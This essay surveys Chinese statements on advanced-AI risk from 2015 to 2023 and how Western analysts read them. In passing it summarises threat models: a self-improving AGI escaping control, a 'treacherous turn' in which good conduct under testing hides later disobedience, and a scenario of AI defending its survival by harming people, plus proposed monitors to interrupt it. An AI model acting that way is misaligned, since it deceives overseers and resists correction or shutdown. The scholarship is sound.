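# Chinese statements of concern about AI risk before 2024 and their reception in the West

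## Who speaks about AI in China, and what Western debate assumed

Chinese scientists, research institutes and government committees published statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from 2015, several years before the chatbot ChatGPT made the subject common. One of the best known is the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of May 2019, a list of fifteen guidelines from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research body. In the last one, the drafters call for continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. In 2023, much of the English-language discussion still went on as if nobody in China had raised such risks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation concerned with AI safety, recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that "some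 influential voices" had argued in 2023 that China does not care about the risks of AI, or is unlikely to act on them.

The 2019 clause does not by itself refute those voices. It takes little effort to call for research in a set of principles, and the research may never be done. How much weight the clause deserved depends on who was speaking and with what authority, which is hard to judge from outside China.

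### The dangers in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work a human can. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans in every kind of intellectual ability. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Chinese authors often write of "strong AI", which may cover both, and Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explained AGI to English readers as AI more intelligent than humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

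According to a familiar argument that connects these terms, an AI system that does research as well as a person can also do research on AI. It might improve its own design, and each improved version might do the same, until it far surpassed the people who built it. If its aims differed from theirs and they could no longer switch it off, the result could be catastrophic even if no one intended harm. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that scientists disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. Some people in AI policy regard the subject as a distraction from existing harms, such as biased sentencing algorithms.

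Two Chinese words make official texts harder to interpret. *Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (freedom from accidents) and "security" (protection from adversaries or from threats to the state). *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", may refer to a system's behaviour, to a supply chain, or to content and its social effects. An official who wants AI to be *anquan* and *kekong* may be thinking of AI escaping human control, of foreign chip suppliers, or of unwelcome political posts.

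### Who speaks, and with what authority

A statement about human control over AI binds people far more when it comes from the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, part of the country's top leadership, than when it comes from a professor. The committee's plenums, held once or twice a year, set the government's strategic direction, and *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) counts their documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leaders think. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, has rarely addressed specific questions of AI regulation. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes him as setting the overall direction and acting as the final backstop. When Xi said in a 2018 speech that China must ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, he gave officials a goal and left the details to them. No lower body will openly contradict such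 a statement, but it is general enough that officials can present many policies as fulfilling it.

The State Council, roughly equivalent to the American cabinet, comes next. Its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 mainly promotes the industry, but it also sets a timetable for AI rules up to 2030. Such plans assign work to the ministries, which write most of the binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the drafting of regulations on recommendation algorithms (2021) and deepfakes (2022). Both require companies to file information about their algorithms in a state registry and to assess their *anquan*. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), whose advisers wrote most plainly about human control over AI, played a large part in the 2017 plan but signed neither regulation.

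Those advisers sat on an expert committee on AI governance that MOST set up in March 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists seven members: five academics and one member each from the technology companies JD.com and Megvii. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University, chaired it. The committee published eight governance principles in June 2019 and a set of ethical norms in September 2021. Sheehan classes the norms as soft law from a single ministry, which need not represent the views of the Party leadership. A foreign reader could easily overestimate the authority of such a text. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in an English-language database of AI policy, calls the principles "aspirational" but also lists them as enacted by the central government.

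Standards bodies and state think tanks cannot compel anyone, but regulators can give their work some force. TC260, a committee of the national standards body, writes technical documents for AI developers. According to Ng, one from February 2024 now largely shapes the self-assessments that the binding regulations require. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It probably has a good deal of influence over companies because of its leading role in the country's AI industry alliance, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes.

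BAAI is somewhat further from the government. It is a nonprofit founded in 2018 that does research and supports the AI industry in Beijing. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reports that BAAI released its principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Still, the drafters offered the text only as "an initiative", and it contains no deadlines or penalties.

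Universities are closer to the state than a Western reader may expect. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national objectives. A professor's paper still commits only the people who wrote it. How freely they write is a matter of judgement. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay on three senior scientists, suggests that experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They have considerable room to say what they think in fields where the leadership has not yet settled its view. Sheehan found in 2023 that AI regulation was still such a field, perhaps because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had spent decades defending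 a position on them.

The same few people also appear at several of these levels, so counting documents overestimates the number of independent voices. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, sat on the MOST expert committee, and signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023. Huang Tiejun has been a professor at Peking University, a member of the same committee, and the head of BAAI.

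### Why academics have the government's ear

In the United States, technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy. Chinese business leaders, in Sheehan's account, are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies instead, and officials consult them when developing policy. Singer and colleagues call academics "main conduits for policy ideas" who supply technical expertise, bring in perspectives from abroad, and frequently advise high-level leaders. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who directs a major AI laboratory, is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership.

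The contrast with America has limits. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder term for deepfakes, and the 2022 regulation used it in its title. Scholars also do not decide policy. Sheehan places them in a "world of ideas" with journalists and corporate lobbyists, where people debate problems and remedies before the bureaucracy chooses what it wants. The bureaucracy sometimes draws heavily on these discussions. After academics and journalists documented the plight of food-delivery workers, the 2021 rules on algorithms included protections for them. A warning about superintelligence from someone of Gao's standing had a fair chance of reaching senior officials, though they might not have acted on it.

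### Thirteen statements, 2015 to 2023

The following table gives the language in which each text first appeared. Most of the official entries come from the two papers by Sheehan, and most of the early scholarly ones from *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

| Date | Statement | Speaker | Level of authority | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Article on a machine "superbrain" | Huang Tiejun | Individual scholar | Chinese |
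| 20 July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | State Council | Chinese |
| 2018 | Speech on safe, reliable and controllable AI | Xi Jinping | Party leadership | Chinese |
| 25 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI with universities and an industry league | State-backed institute | Chinese and English |
| 17 June 2019 | Governance Principles for New Generation AI | MOST expert committee | Expert committee | Chinese |
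| 2021 | Paper on countermeasures to the risks of AGI | Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five co-authors | Individual scholars | Chinese |
| 25 September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | MOST expert committee | Expert committee | Chinese |
| 2022 | Speech on the difficulty of controlling neural networks | Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | Individual scholar | Chinese |
| March 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause in AI development | Huang Tiejun among the signatories | Individuals | English |
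| 30 May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety | Zeng Yi among the signatories | Individuals | English |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | Party leadership | Chinese |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the most advanced AI | Chinese government, with a MOST vice minister attending | Ministry | English |
| November 2023 | Report on the governance of large models | CAICT | State think tank | Chinese |

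The Beijing AI Principles are dated 25 May, and Xinhua gives the same date, but New America gives 28 May.

A list like this can make early concern look more common than it was. Concordia AI surveyed the field in October 2023. Its summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, treats the leading experts who worried about advanced AI as early as 2016 as exceptions. More academics took up the subject after the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but even then it was not common enough to get a dedicated discussion at either of China's two main AI conferences. The three entries in the table that appeared only in English were all international documents from 2023.

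### Four groups of Western readers

"Western debate" here means English-language discussion of AI risk. Four groups took part in it, and they read Chinese texts for different purposes, if they read them at all.

The news media treated the Beijing AI Principles as one of many sets of AI principles. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) listed them in a chronology with similar documents from Google, IBM and the OECD, and the trade site Packt Hub said they were a surprise for many, given China's reputation for using AI to monitor its citizens. AI-ethics scholars, the second group, study matters such as bias, privacy and accountability. They and data-protection specialists had easy access to the text because the German journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit* reprinted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) that October, including the clause on superintelligence.

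China specialists read and translate the originals. New America posted a full English translation of the MOST committee's principles on the day of their release.

The fourth group is the AI-safety community, which includes the researchers and organisations whose main worry is loss of control, and the think tanks and officials around them. Chinese statements about superintelligence should have mattered most to these readers. Some knew of such statements and were unimpressed. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong, in *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety community*, warned against reading much into a passage in a Peking University paper. The Washington think tank CNAS carried a commentary titled *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* on 30 May 2023, the same day Zeng Yi's signature appeared under the statement on extinction risk.

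The Chinese statements put in question a Western assumption, which was roughly that hardly anyone of standing in China worries about losing control of AI, and so China will not slow down or accept limits for the sake of safety. This combines a claim about what people in China thought and said with a prediction about what the state would do. The claim has lasted well beyond 2023. In June 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the think tank CSBA told a congressional hearing of his "suspicion" that China had no parallel conversation about the risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes his remark as typical of people who do not read Chinese.

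## Three views of what Western observers missed

By June 2025 Mahnken's suspicion was plainly wrong, because Chinese scientists had been publishing warnings about advanced AI for ten years. It is harder to say whether a Western analyst who thought the same in 2019 or 2022 made a serious mistake. On the overlooked view, the concern was real and Western debate missed it. On the discounted view, informed readers knew the Chinese texts and had good reasons to give them little weight. On the marginal view, so few people in China shared the concern before 2023 that there was little to miss. The writers closest to these positions do not use these labels, and none sets out the argument premise by premise.

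### The overlooked view

Jeffrey Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued since he was a graduate student at Oxford that people in China do discuss the ethics and safety of AI. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, listed four myths about Chinese AI. The fourth was that there was "little to no discussion of issues of AI ethics and safety in China". In response, he cited a November 2017 book by researchers from Tencent and the state think tank CAICT, who called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. In June 2018, Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced English readers to an essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who regards superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding wrote that it was time to dispel the "fiction that there are no discussions of AI ethics happening in China". This myth was still familiar in February 2020,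 when 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* opened with a question to listeners about how many of the four myths they had heard.

At full strength, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before 2023, Chinese authors published statements about the dangers of advanced AI that anyone could read.
2. Some of these statements concerned loss of control over AGI or superintelligence, and not only privacy, bias or unemployment.
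3. Their authors had standing: they ran major laboratories or advised ministries.
4. Most of the Western debate proceeded without the statements.
5. Western observers therefore missed a real concern, and based their expectations of China on a silence that did not exist.

Ding's sentence about the "fiction" does not establish the second premise. "AI ethics" includes privacy and the choices of self-driving cars, so a reader could accept the sentence and still believe nobody in China worried about superintelligence. Ding was more specific a year later in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), where he wrote that Chinese thinkers were engaged with "the risks of human-level machine intelligence and beyond". He named Zhao and Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University who thought researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible.

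*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reaches the same conclusion partly from common sense. It calls the assumption of Chinese silence "quite silly", because Chinese researchers have read the same science fiction as everyone else, many of them follow the same online debates, and people anywhere tend to be anxious when the world changes in ways they can't control. These reasons make a complete absence of concern very unlikely, but they don't show how many people were concerned, or how early.

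### The discounted view

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by the Berlin think tank MERICS in June 2021, makes the fullest case for discounting the Chinese texts. MERICS's analysts knew the Beijing AI Principles, the principles of the MOST expert committee and the ethics codes of the large technology companies. They advised European policymakers to treat the government's rhetoric on AI ethics "with great caution" because they found a large gap between the principles and what officials and companies did. They considered the gap particularly pronounced in China, where the Party relies on AI to maintain political control, though other countries have one too. The facial recognition company Megvii, for instance, had an AI ethics committee, but one of the foreign experts it listed as members said he had never joined. MERICS also named Megvii among the companies with links to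 software for tracking ethnic minorities.

In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, made an argument about what "AI safety" means in China. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed a pledge on AI safety the previous December, and some Western analysts took it as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risks. Colville pointed out that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to a set of national standards on AI safety. These standards require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two replied only with statements about the government's good work, and the third named some programmes but steered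 him towards government-sponsored ones.

Together these writers supply most of the following argument.

1. Western specialists knew the main Chinese texts.
2. The texts bound nobody.
3. The government that endorsed principles of fairness and privacy also used AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.
4. When Chinese officials spoke of "safety" and "control", they often meant the political security of the Party.
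5. Statements of this kind are weak evidence that anyone in power feared losing control of AI.
6. Western readers were therefore right to give them little weight.

China's surveillance of its citizens is a good reason to distrust the government's promises about their rights, but a government that spies on its citizens can also fear a machine it cannot switch off. A Party preoccupied with control may even have its own reasons to restrain such machines. As one reader commented under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* in April 2023, if Beijing sees powerful AI as a threat to stability, it might agree to limits without worrying about extinction.

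MERICS does not draw the full conclusion. It accepts that "genuine concern for AI ethics" exists in China alongside the surveillance, and it warns against treating all academic work as an instrument of the state. Its caution applies mainly to the government, and its doubts about "empty commitments" apply to companies. Colville's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it bears on the earlier statements only if official usage was much the same before then. It also has little bearing on scholars who described the danger in plain technical terms.

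### Cheap talk

The discounted view rests on a general argument about statements that carry no penalty for the speaker. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk". The opposite is a costly signal. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a pledge or commitment that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or monetary loss. The prospect of that loss deters people who do not mean what they say.

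A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government seriously fears losing control of AI. A worried government would probably publish a principle on the subject, say with a probability of 90 per cent. An unworried one might do so as well, to look responsible or to keep its place in international negotiations, say with a probability of 60 per cent. Once the principle appears, the chance that the government is worried becomes

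(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

The analyst's estimate has moved from 20 to 27 per cent. Suppose instead that the government cancels a valuable AI project on safety grounds. A worried government might do this only 30 per cent of the time, and an unworried one, say, 2 per cent. The same formula would then raise the estimate from 20 to about 79 per cent. The size of the change depends on how much more likely a sincere actor is to take the action than an insincere one.

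By this measure, some of the Chinese statements are weaker evidence of sincere concern than others. Sheehan notes that the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had another reason to sign, since they feared exclusion from international rule-making. A professor who lectures in Chinese to a Chinese audience has much less to gain from impressing foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on sources of this type, which nobody promoted in English, and finds it very unlikely that they were meant to deceive the outside world. The paper considers it plausible that some experts spoke up mainly to present themselves as far-sighted, and more likely where their engagement is recent and thin. This motive is therefore less likely for a scholar such as Huang Tiejun, who was writing about machine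 superintelligence in 2015, than for someone who took up the subject after ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whether Chinese scholars took a professional risk by publishing early warnings. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a LessWrong contributor who posts as Lao Mein claimed that "weird ideas are penalized a lot more harshly" in China than in America. If warnings about superintelligence counted as weird, scholars who published them took a risk, and their warnings deserved more weight for it. But a month later, in *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein wrote that Chinese people find AI safety less weird than Westerners do. In that case the warnings carried little professional risk, but they also met a more receptive audience.

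A single Chinese paper on the dangers of superintelligence refutes the claim that nobody in China discusses them, however easy the paper was to write. But even many such papers would do little to weaken a forecast that the Chinese state will not accept limits on AI. The case for discounting these papers therefore defends Western forecasts much better than it defends the belief that there was no discussion.

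### The marginal view

Lao Mein states the marginal view most bluntly, in two posts from April and May 2023. Some people in the AI-safety community had read new Chinese guidelines on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to restrain the technology. Lao Mein, writing as an insider, called the guidelines a "PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing. In the second post, Lao Mein estimated that ten to twenty people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates. In Lao Mein's account, these Western readers had noticed a Chinese text and made too much of it, the reverse of the error Ding complained of.

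The figure was a guess, and one reader objected that the April post offered almost no evidence. Another said their interview on AI safety with a Chinese magazine had drawn more than 100,000 views. Ding's own work provides firmer numbers. His 2018 report found that only one of the more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked at a Chinese institution. Attendance, however, reflects contact with Western organisers as much as concern in China. In June 2023, Ding's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* described a more relevant source, a review of some two dozen Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022. About half came with a discussion of ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content rather than AGI.

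The argument can be put in five steps.

1. Before 2023 some Chinese scholars did worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI.
2. They were few, and most Chinese AI researchers gave the subject little attention.
3. The binding rules of the period dealt with online content and the treatment of users and workers, not with loss of control.
4. A concern that has spread neither through the profession nor into law is a poor guide to what a country will do.
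5. Western observers who left it out of account before 2023 therefore lost little.

The fourth step is open to dispute, because a few people can matter a good deal if officials consult them. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), trace the origins of China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes to "a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s". An observer trying to anticipate Chinese policy would have done well to follow that group. "Marginal" also needs a standard of comparison. Fear of superintelligence was a minority interest in America too for many years, and Lao Mein conceded that China in 2023 might be where the United States had been in 2004.

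### Where Sheehan stands

Sheehan's August 2024 history has evidence for all three views. He presents the 2021 paper on AGI by Gao Wen and his co-authors as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks, which supports the overlooked view. He also thinks that Chinese leaders who called for "controllable" AI in those years were concerned mainly with national security and sovereign control, which supports the discounted view. But he judges that before ChatGPT, concern about extreme risks "remained on the margins" of both technical and policy debate, which places him with the marginal view for that period.

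Sheehan disagrees with the discounted view about what happened next. By 2024 he saw "mounting evidence" that China shared the concern, and Colville names him among the analysts who are too quick to see convergence. But he writes that for most of the previous five years it was "unclear" whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fear of extreme risks. A Western analyst who took that position in 2022 would have suspended judgement. People who said that China did not care went further than his evidence allows.

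### Where the views conflict

| Claim | Overlooked view | Discounted view | Marginal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese scholars warned of loss of control before 2023 | Essential | Can accept | Accepts |
| Most of the Western debate did not know of the warnings | Essential | Denies, at least for specialists | Can accept |
| The texts bound nobody | Can accept | Essential | Can accept |
| Officials who spoke of "control" usually meant political or national security | Can accept | Essential | Can accept |
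| Few people in China shared the concern | Can accept | Can accept | Essential |
| The warnings should have changed Western expectations of China | Essential | Denies | Denies |

The overlooked and marginal views overlap, since a concern can be small and still go unnoticed. Ding holds much of both. In 2023 he insisted that Chinese researchers were discussing AGI, and added that these discussions were "not as robust and deep" as those in the West.

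The view that Western readers overlooked the texts and the view that they discounted them seem to contradict each other, but they may describe different readers. An analyst at MERICS could have read and discounted a document that an AI-safety researcher in California had never heard of. A reader could also know a document without having weighed every clause. MERICS discusses how the Beijing AI Principles came about but does not praise any part of them for its treatment of superintelligence; its interest was in practical ethics and state power. The remaining conflict is over the last row of the table and depends on the answers to five questions.

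1. **What did the texts mean?** If "controllable" referred to supply chains and online content, the official documents are poor evidence of a fear of runaway AI. The scholars' papers have to stand on their own wording.
2. **Whom did the speakers represent?** Warnings from a few professors count for more if those professors had influence over ministries, and for less if officials listened to them only on other subjects.
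3. **Who in the West noticed?** The overlooked view needs ignorance among the people who were making claims about China, and it fails if most of them had read the texts.
4. **Why did others not notice?** A reader who could not find or understand a text did not discount it. The discounted view can excuse only people who made a judgement, or who relied on someone who had.
5. **What followed?** Later research, rules and spending could show that the early words were sincere. They could also have been a response to ChatGPT, in which case they would have come about without the early warnings.

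## What Chinese scientists and philosophers wrote before ChatGPT

In a January 2015 article in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly*, Huang Tiejun asked whether people could build a "superbrain", a machine intelligence that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them. He thought engineers would learn to copy the brain's functions and that electronic devices were better components than neurons. In his view, machines could also run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves recursively.

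Huang drew a hopeful conclusion from recursive self-improvement, a step in the usual argument about loss of control. He thought a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people might leave their physical limits behind and join in its further evolution. He admitted that he could be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether "angels or devils" would come. The article is good evidence that a leading Chinese computer scientist took superintelligence seriously in 2015, but not that he feared it.

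A blogger's frightening essay on superintelligence was translated into Chinese in February 2015 and spread widely among ordinary readers on the messaging service WeChat (Wang, 2015). Wang, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, wrote *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), a column in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, to calm these readers. He complained that the essay mixed wild conjecture with hand-drawn charts not based on real data, and he asked whether such theories were science or junk science.

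### Whether to build strong AI, and on what conditions

The federation's magazine returned to the subject in January 2018 with a two-page essay by the Nanjing computer scientist Zhou Zhihua. Huang replied in the next issue. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarizes both sides. Zhou held that recent progress had come from "weak AI", which handles particular tasks, and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI. Because AGI worried him, he advised against actively pursuing it. Huang answered that humanity could not confine itself to weak AI, that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence, and that science still had to solve ultimate questions such as consciousness. Huang co-wrote this summary, so he was not a neutral source, but Jeffrey Ding described Zhou's position in much the same way.

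Advising colleagues not to build a technology is a stronger statement than calling for research on its risks, because it means asking them to give something up. Zhou was asking them to give up little, because he thought few of them were trying to build strong AI.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discussed AI risk in a 2018 essay that Ding translated and summarised. The essay begins with nearer worries about unemployment, estrangement between people, AI weapons, and the dilemmas of self-driving cars. Zhao treats superintelligence separately, as an existential risk, and sets three conditions for making it safe. First, energy must be practically unlimited, for instance through extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines need not compete for resources. Second, engineers must build into an AI system a kind of bomb that destroys the system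 if it tries to modify its own programming. Third, the world needs a new politics, and Zhao proposes *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), his conception of a political order that includes the whole world.

The built-in bomb shows that Zhao had loss of control in mind, since it would be unnecessary if people could count on switching the system off themselves. But a machine able to rewrite its own program might find and disable the bomb first. Read strictly, the conditions come close to a case against superintelligence altogether, since neither boundless energy nor a new world order seems likely to arrive before it. Zhao kept working on the subject and in 2022 published a book on AI, which Xuejian Zhou reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

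Other scholars mentioned the danger in passing. Han Shuifa, a professor of philosophy at Peking University, wrote in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"; Han 2019) that further progress might produce a superintelligence that surpassed humans in every respect and could dominate, enslave or even destroy them. He was mainly interested in how technology changes human nature, and argued that people raise their own intellectual powers as they improve their machines. He also criticised popular opinion for its pessimism and defeatism about AI. If he was right about public opinion, worry about AI was common outside the laboratories in 2019.

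Fang Binxing, who directed a national engineering laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University, was more specific in 2020. In a passage translated in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), he imagined AI systems that evolve until they need to defend their "right to survive" and do not hesitate to harm people to protect themselves. They would then be autonomous and able to fight human beings, with disastrous results for humanity. This is plainly a fear of losing control, because a machine that defends its own existence will resist being shut down. Fang's sentence begins with "if", however, and does not indicate how likely he thought this was.

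### A paper on keeping AGI under control

The 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing, Huang, Gao Wen and others treats the problem far more systematically. A consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded it, and it appeared under a heading about the *anquan* and "indigenous and controllable" development of AI.

Liu and colleagues define AGI as a single system that handles many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas weak AI needs a new system for each kind. They do not believe better algorithms for weak AI will be enough to reach AGI. They look instead to computers modelled on the brain, which researchers may be able to build once they have analysed animal and human brains in finer detail, perhaps within twenty years. They also expect AGI to be conscious and have its own values. English-language writers on AI risk more often argue that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

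They trace the danger to three sources, of which only the last is loss of control in the full sense.

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** Suppose a brain-like computer diagnoses a patient. Doctors can judge its reliability only from statistics, since they cannot see which facts about the patient led to the diagnosis. They also cannot be sure that some pattern of noise has not distorted the result, and an attacker might exploit this.
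- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are ordinary engineering failures. A European rocket launch failed because a number was too long for the hardware, and a "flash crash" on Wall Street, which Liu and colleagues attribute to false assumptions in the software, cost over a trillion dollars by their account. They add that hackers would probably attack an AGI in wide use.
- **Autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.** People can control the initial system well. An AGI, however, could design the rules of its own further evolution, and do so much more efficiently than people can. Each round of improvement would speed up the next, until the system was far beyond human understanding.

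Liu and colleagues propose assessing these risks by looking at a system's ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape in which higher ground represents tasks that are harder for computers, and a rising sea represents what computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because computers then take over that work from people.

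People need not fear harm from AI while it is weak and they can control it. Its motivation becomes a concern once it is strong enough to disobey, because it is hard to tell whether AI that has surpassed people and become conscious will keep following orders. Liu and colleagues call this the "treacherous turn", a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Their brief remarks on behaviour are the most clearly about control, rather than censorship or foreign suppliers. They compare people and an AGI to a principal and an agent, the terms economists use when one party acts on behalf of another and may have aims of its own. Because an AGI can work out its own strategy, good conduct in early tests does not show that it will be reliable later, so any method that relies on observing behaviour may fail.

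Liu and colleagues propose defences in two stages. During research, they want scientists to make models interpretable, with help from neuroscience and mathematics, and to restrict an AGI with explicit rules for each action, because the values inside a complex network are very hard to inspect. A monitoring system, which they compare to a computer's immune system, should watch the AGI's conduct over time and interrupt it from outside if it departs from acceptable values. They also want common standards for model design, training, data and safety.

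Liu and colleagues write that once AGI is in use, people must guard against their own mistakes, and they recall a fatal airliner accident in which a faulty automatic system prevented the pilots from taking over. But their main proposal for this stage is to shape the machine's motives in advance, and they discuss four methods for doing so from Bostrom's book.

1. **Direct specification** means writing down rules or goals for the machine. Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human leaves both "harm" and "human" undefined. A machine told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
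2. **Domestication** means shaping the system so that it limits its own ambitions and keeps its actions within a prescribed range.
3. **Augmentation** starts from an agent whose motives are already good and raises its intelligence. It is hard to guarantee that the motives will survive the change.
4. **Indirect specification** gives the machine a procedure for working out the right norms, so that people need not state them all.

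The paper finds none of these completely satisfactory, because an AI may face endlessly varied situations and people cannot watch its motives all the time. It therefore favors loading human values into the machine itself, so that it avoids harm of its own accord. The paper ends with calls for international cooperation and the training of more specialists, and with its best-known claim, that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" (in Wasil and Durgin's translation).

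The word "default" limits the claim to a world in which nobody has prepared. Liu and colleagues want researchers to design a controlled intelligence explosion whose starting conditions keep the outcome within acceptable limits. Unlike Zhou Zhihua, they never suggest that researchers should avoid pursuing AGI, and they describe it as something humanity wants and is already building.

The paper has serious weaknesses. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "rather meandering" and perhaps conceptually confused. The paper recommends meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, as a way to make AGI more interpretable, although such an abstract mechanism might be even harder to interpret than today's models. It presents evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, but a paragraph later says that repeating the evolution of those values would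 be extremely difficult and could work only in a complete simulation of a human brain. The meaning of "consciousness" also changes from one passage to another. The Chinese text uses the same term, *zizhu yishi* ("autonomous consciousness"), for the thing that nobody can control and, in the chapter on defences, for something that researchers should explore how to produce.

An engineer could not do much with such a plan, but the paper is confused mostly about remedies. It describes the danger clearly enough, as a machine that improves itself, outgrows its makers and stops obeying them. The paper's dependence on Bostrom is a better reason for scepticism. It cites his book five times, including for the treacherous turn and the methods of shaping motives, so the seven authors may have been mostly summarising foreign work. But Huang, at least, had been writing about self-improving machines for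 six years by then, and many Americans who worry about superintelligence learned the argument from the same book.

Liu and colleagues wrote that Chinese universities and companies concentrate on developing AI and pay little attention to AGI safety, and that China was behind the international frontier in this area. They did not claim to speak for their profession. The journal's website lists about 23,800 visits to the paper and no citations, though a single site's count can miss many citations.

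### Control over simple machines

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, used the word "control" in a different sense at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

Zhang was talking about the neural networks of the day, which he considered neither robust nor explainable nor controllable. Engineers could not fully predict or correct these systems, but they could still switch them off. Out of context, his remark sounds more alarming than anything in the 2021 paper. He was worried about harms such as biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, which he regarded as more of an immediate problem than a long-term one. He proposed rigorous evaluation, and supervision of research,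 development and use. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

Still, his argument has some bearing on more capable machines. Zhang sees a tension between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" to become intelligent. If he is right, the trouble with today's networks will not disappear as they improve, and may get worse. On other occasions Zhang has said outright that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines need restrictions. Those statements are better evidence that he feared superintelligence than the more quotable one from Wuzhen.

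### Chinese authors who were not worried

Other Chinese writers knew the warnings and rejected them. An essay in People's Tribune, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), argued that machines would not escape control under existing conditions. If people did lose control of AI, it would be much like losing control of an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant. The essay maintained that AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go, was still only a tool.

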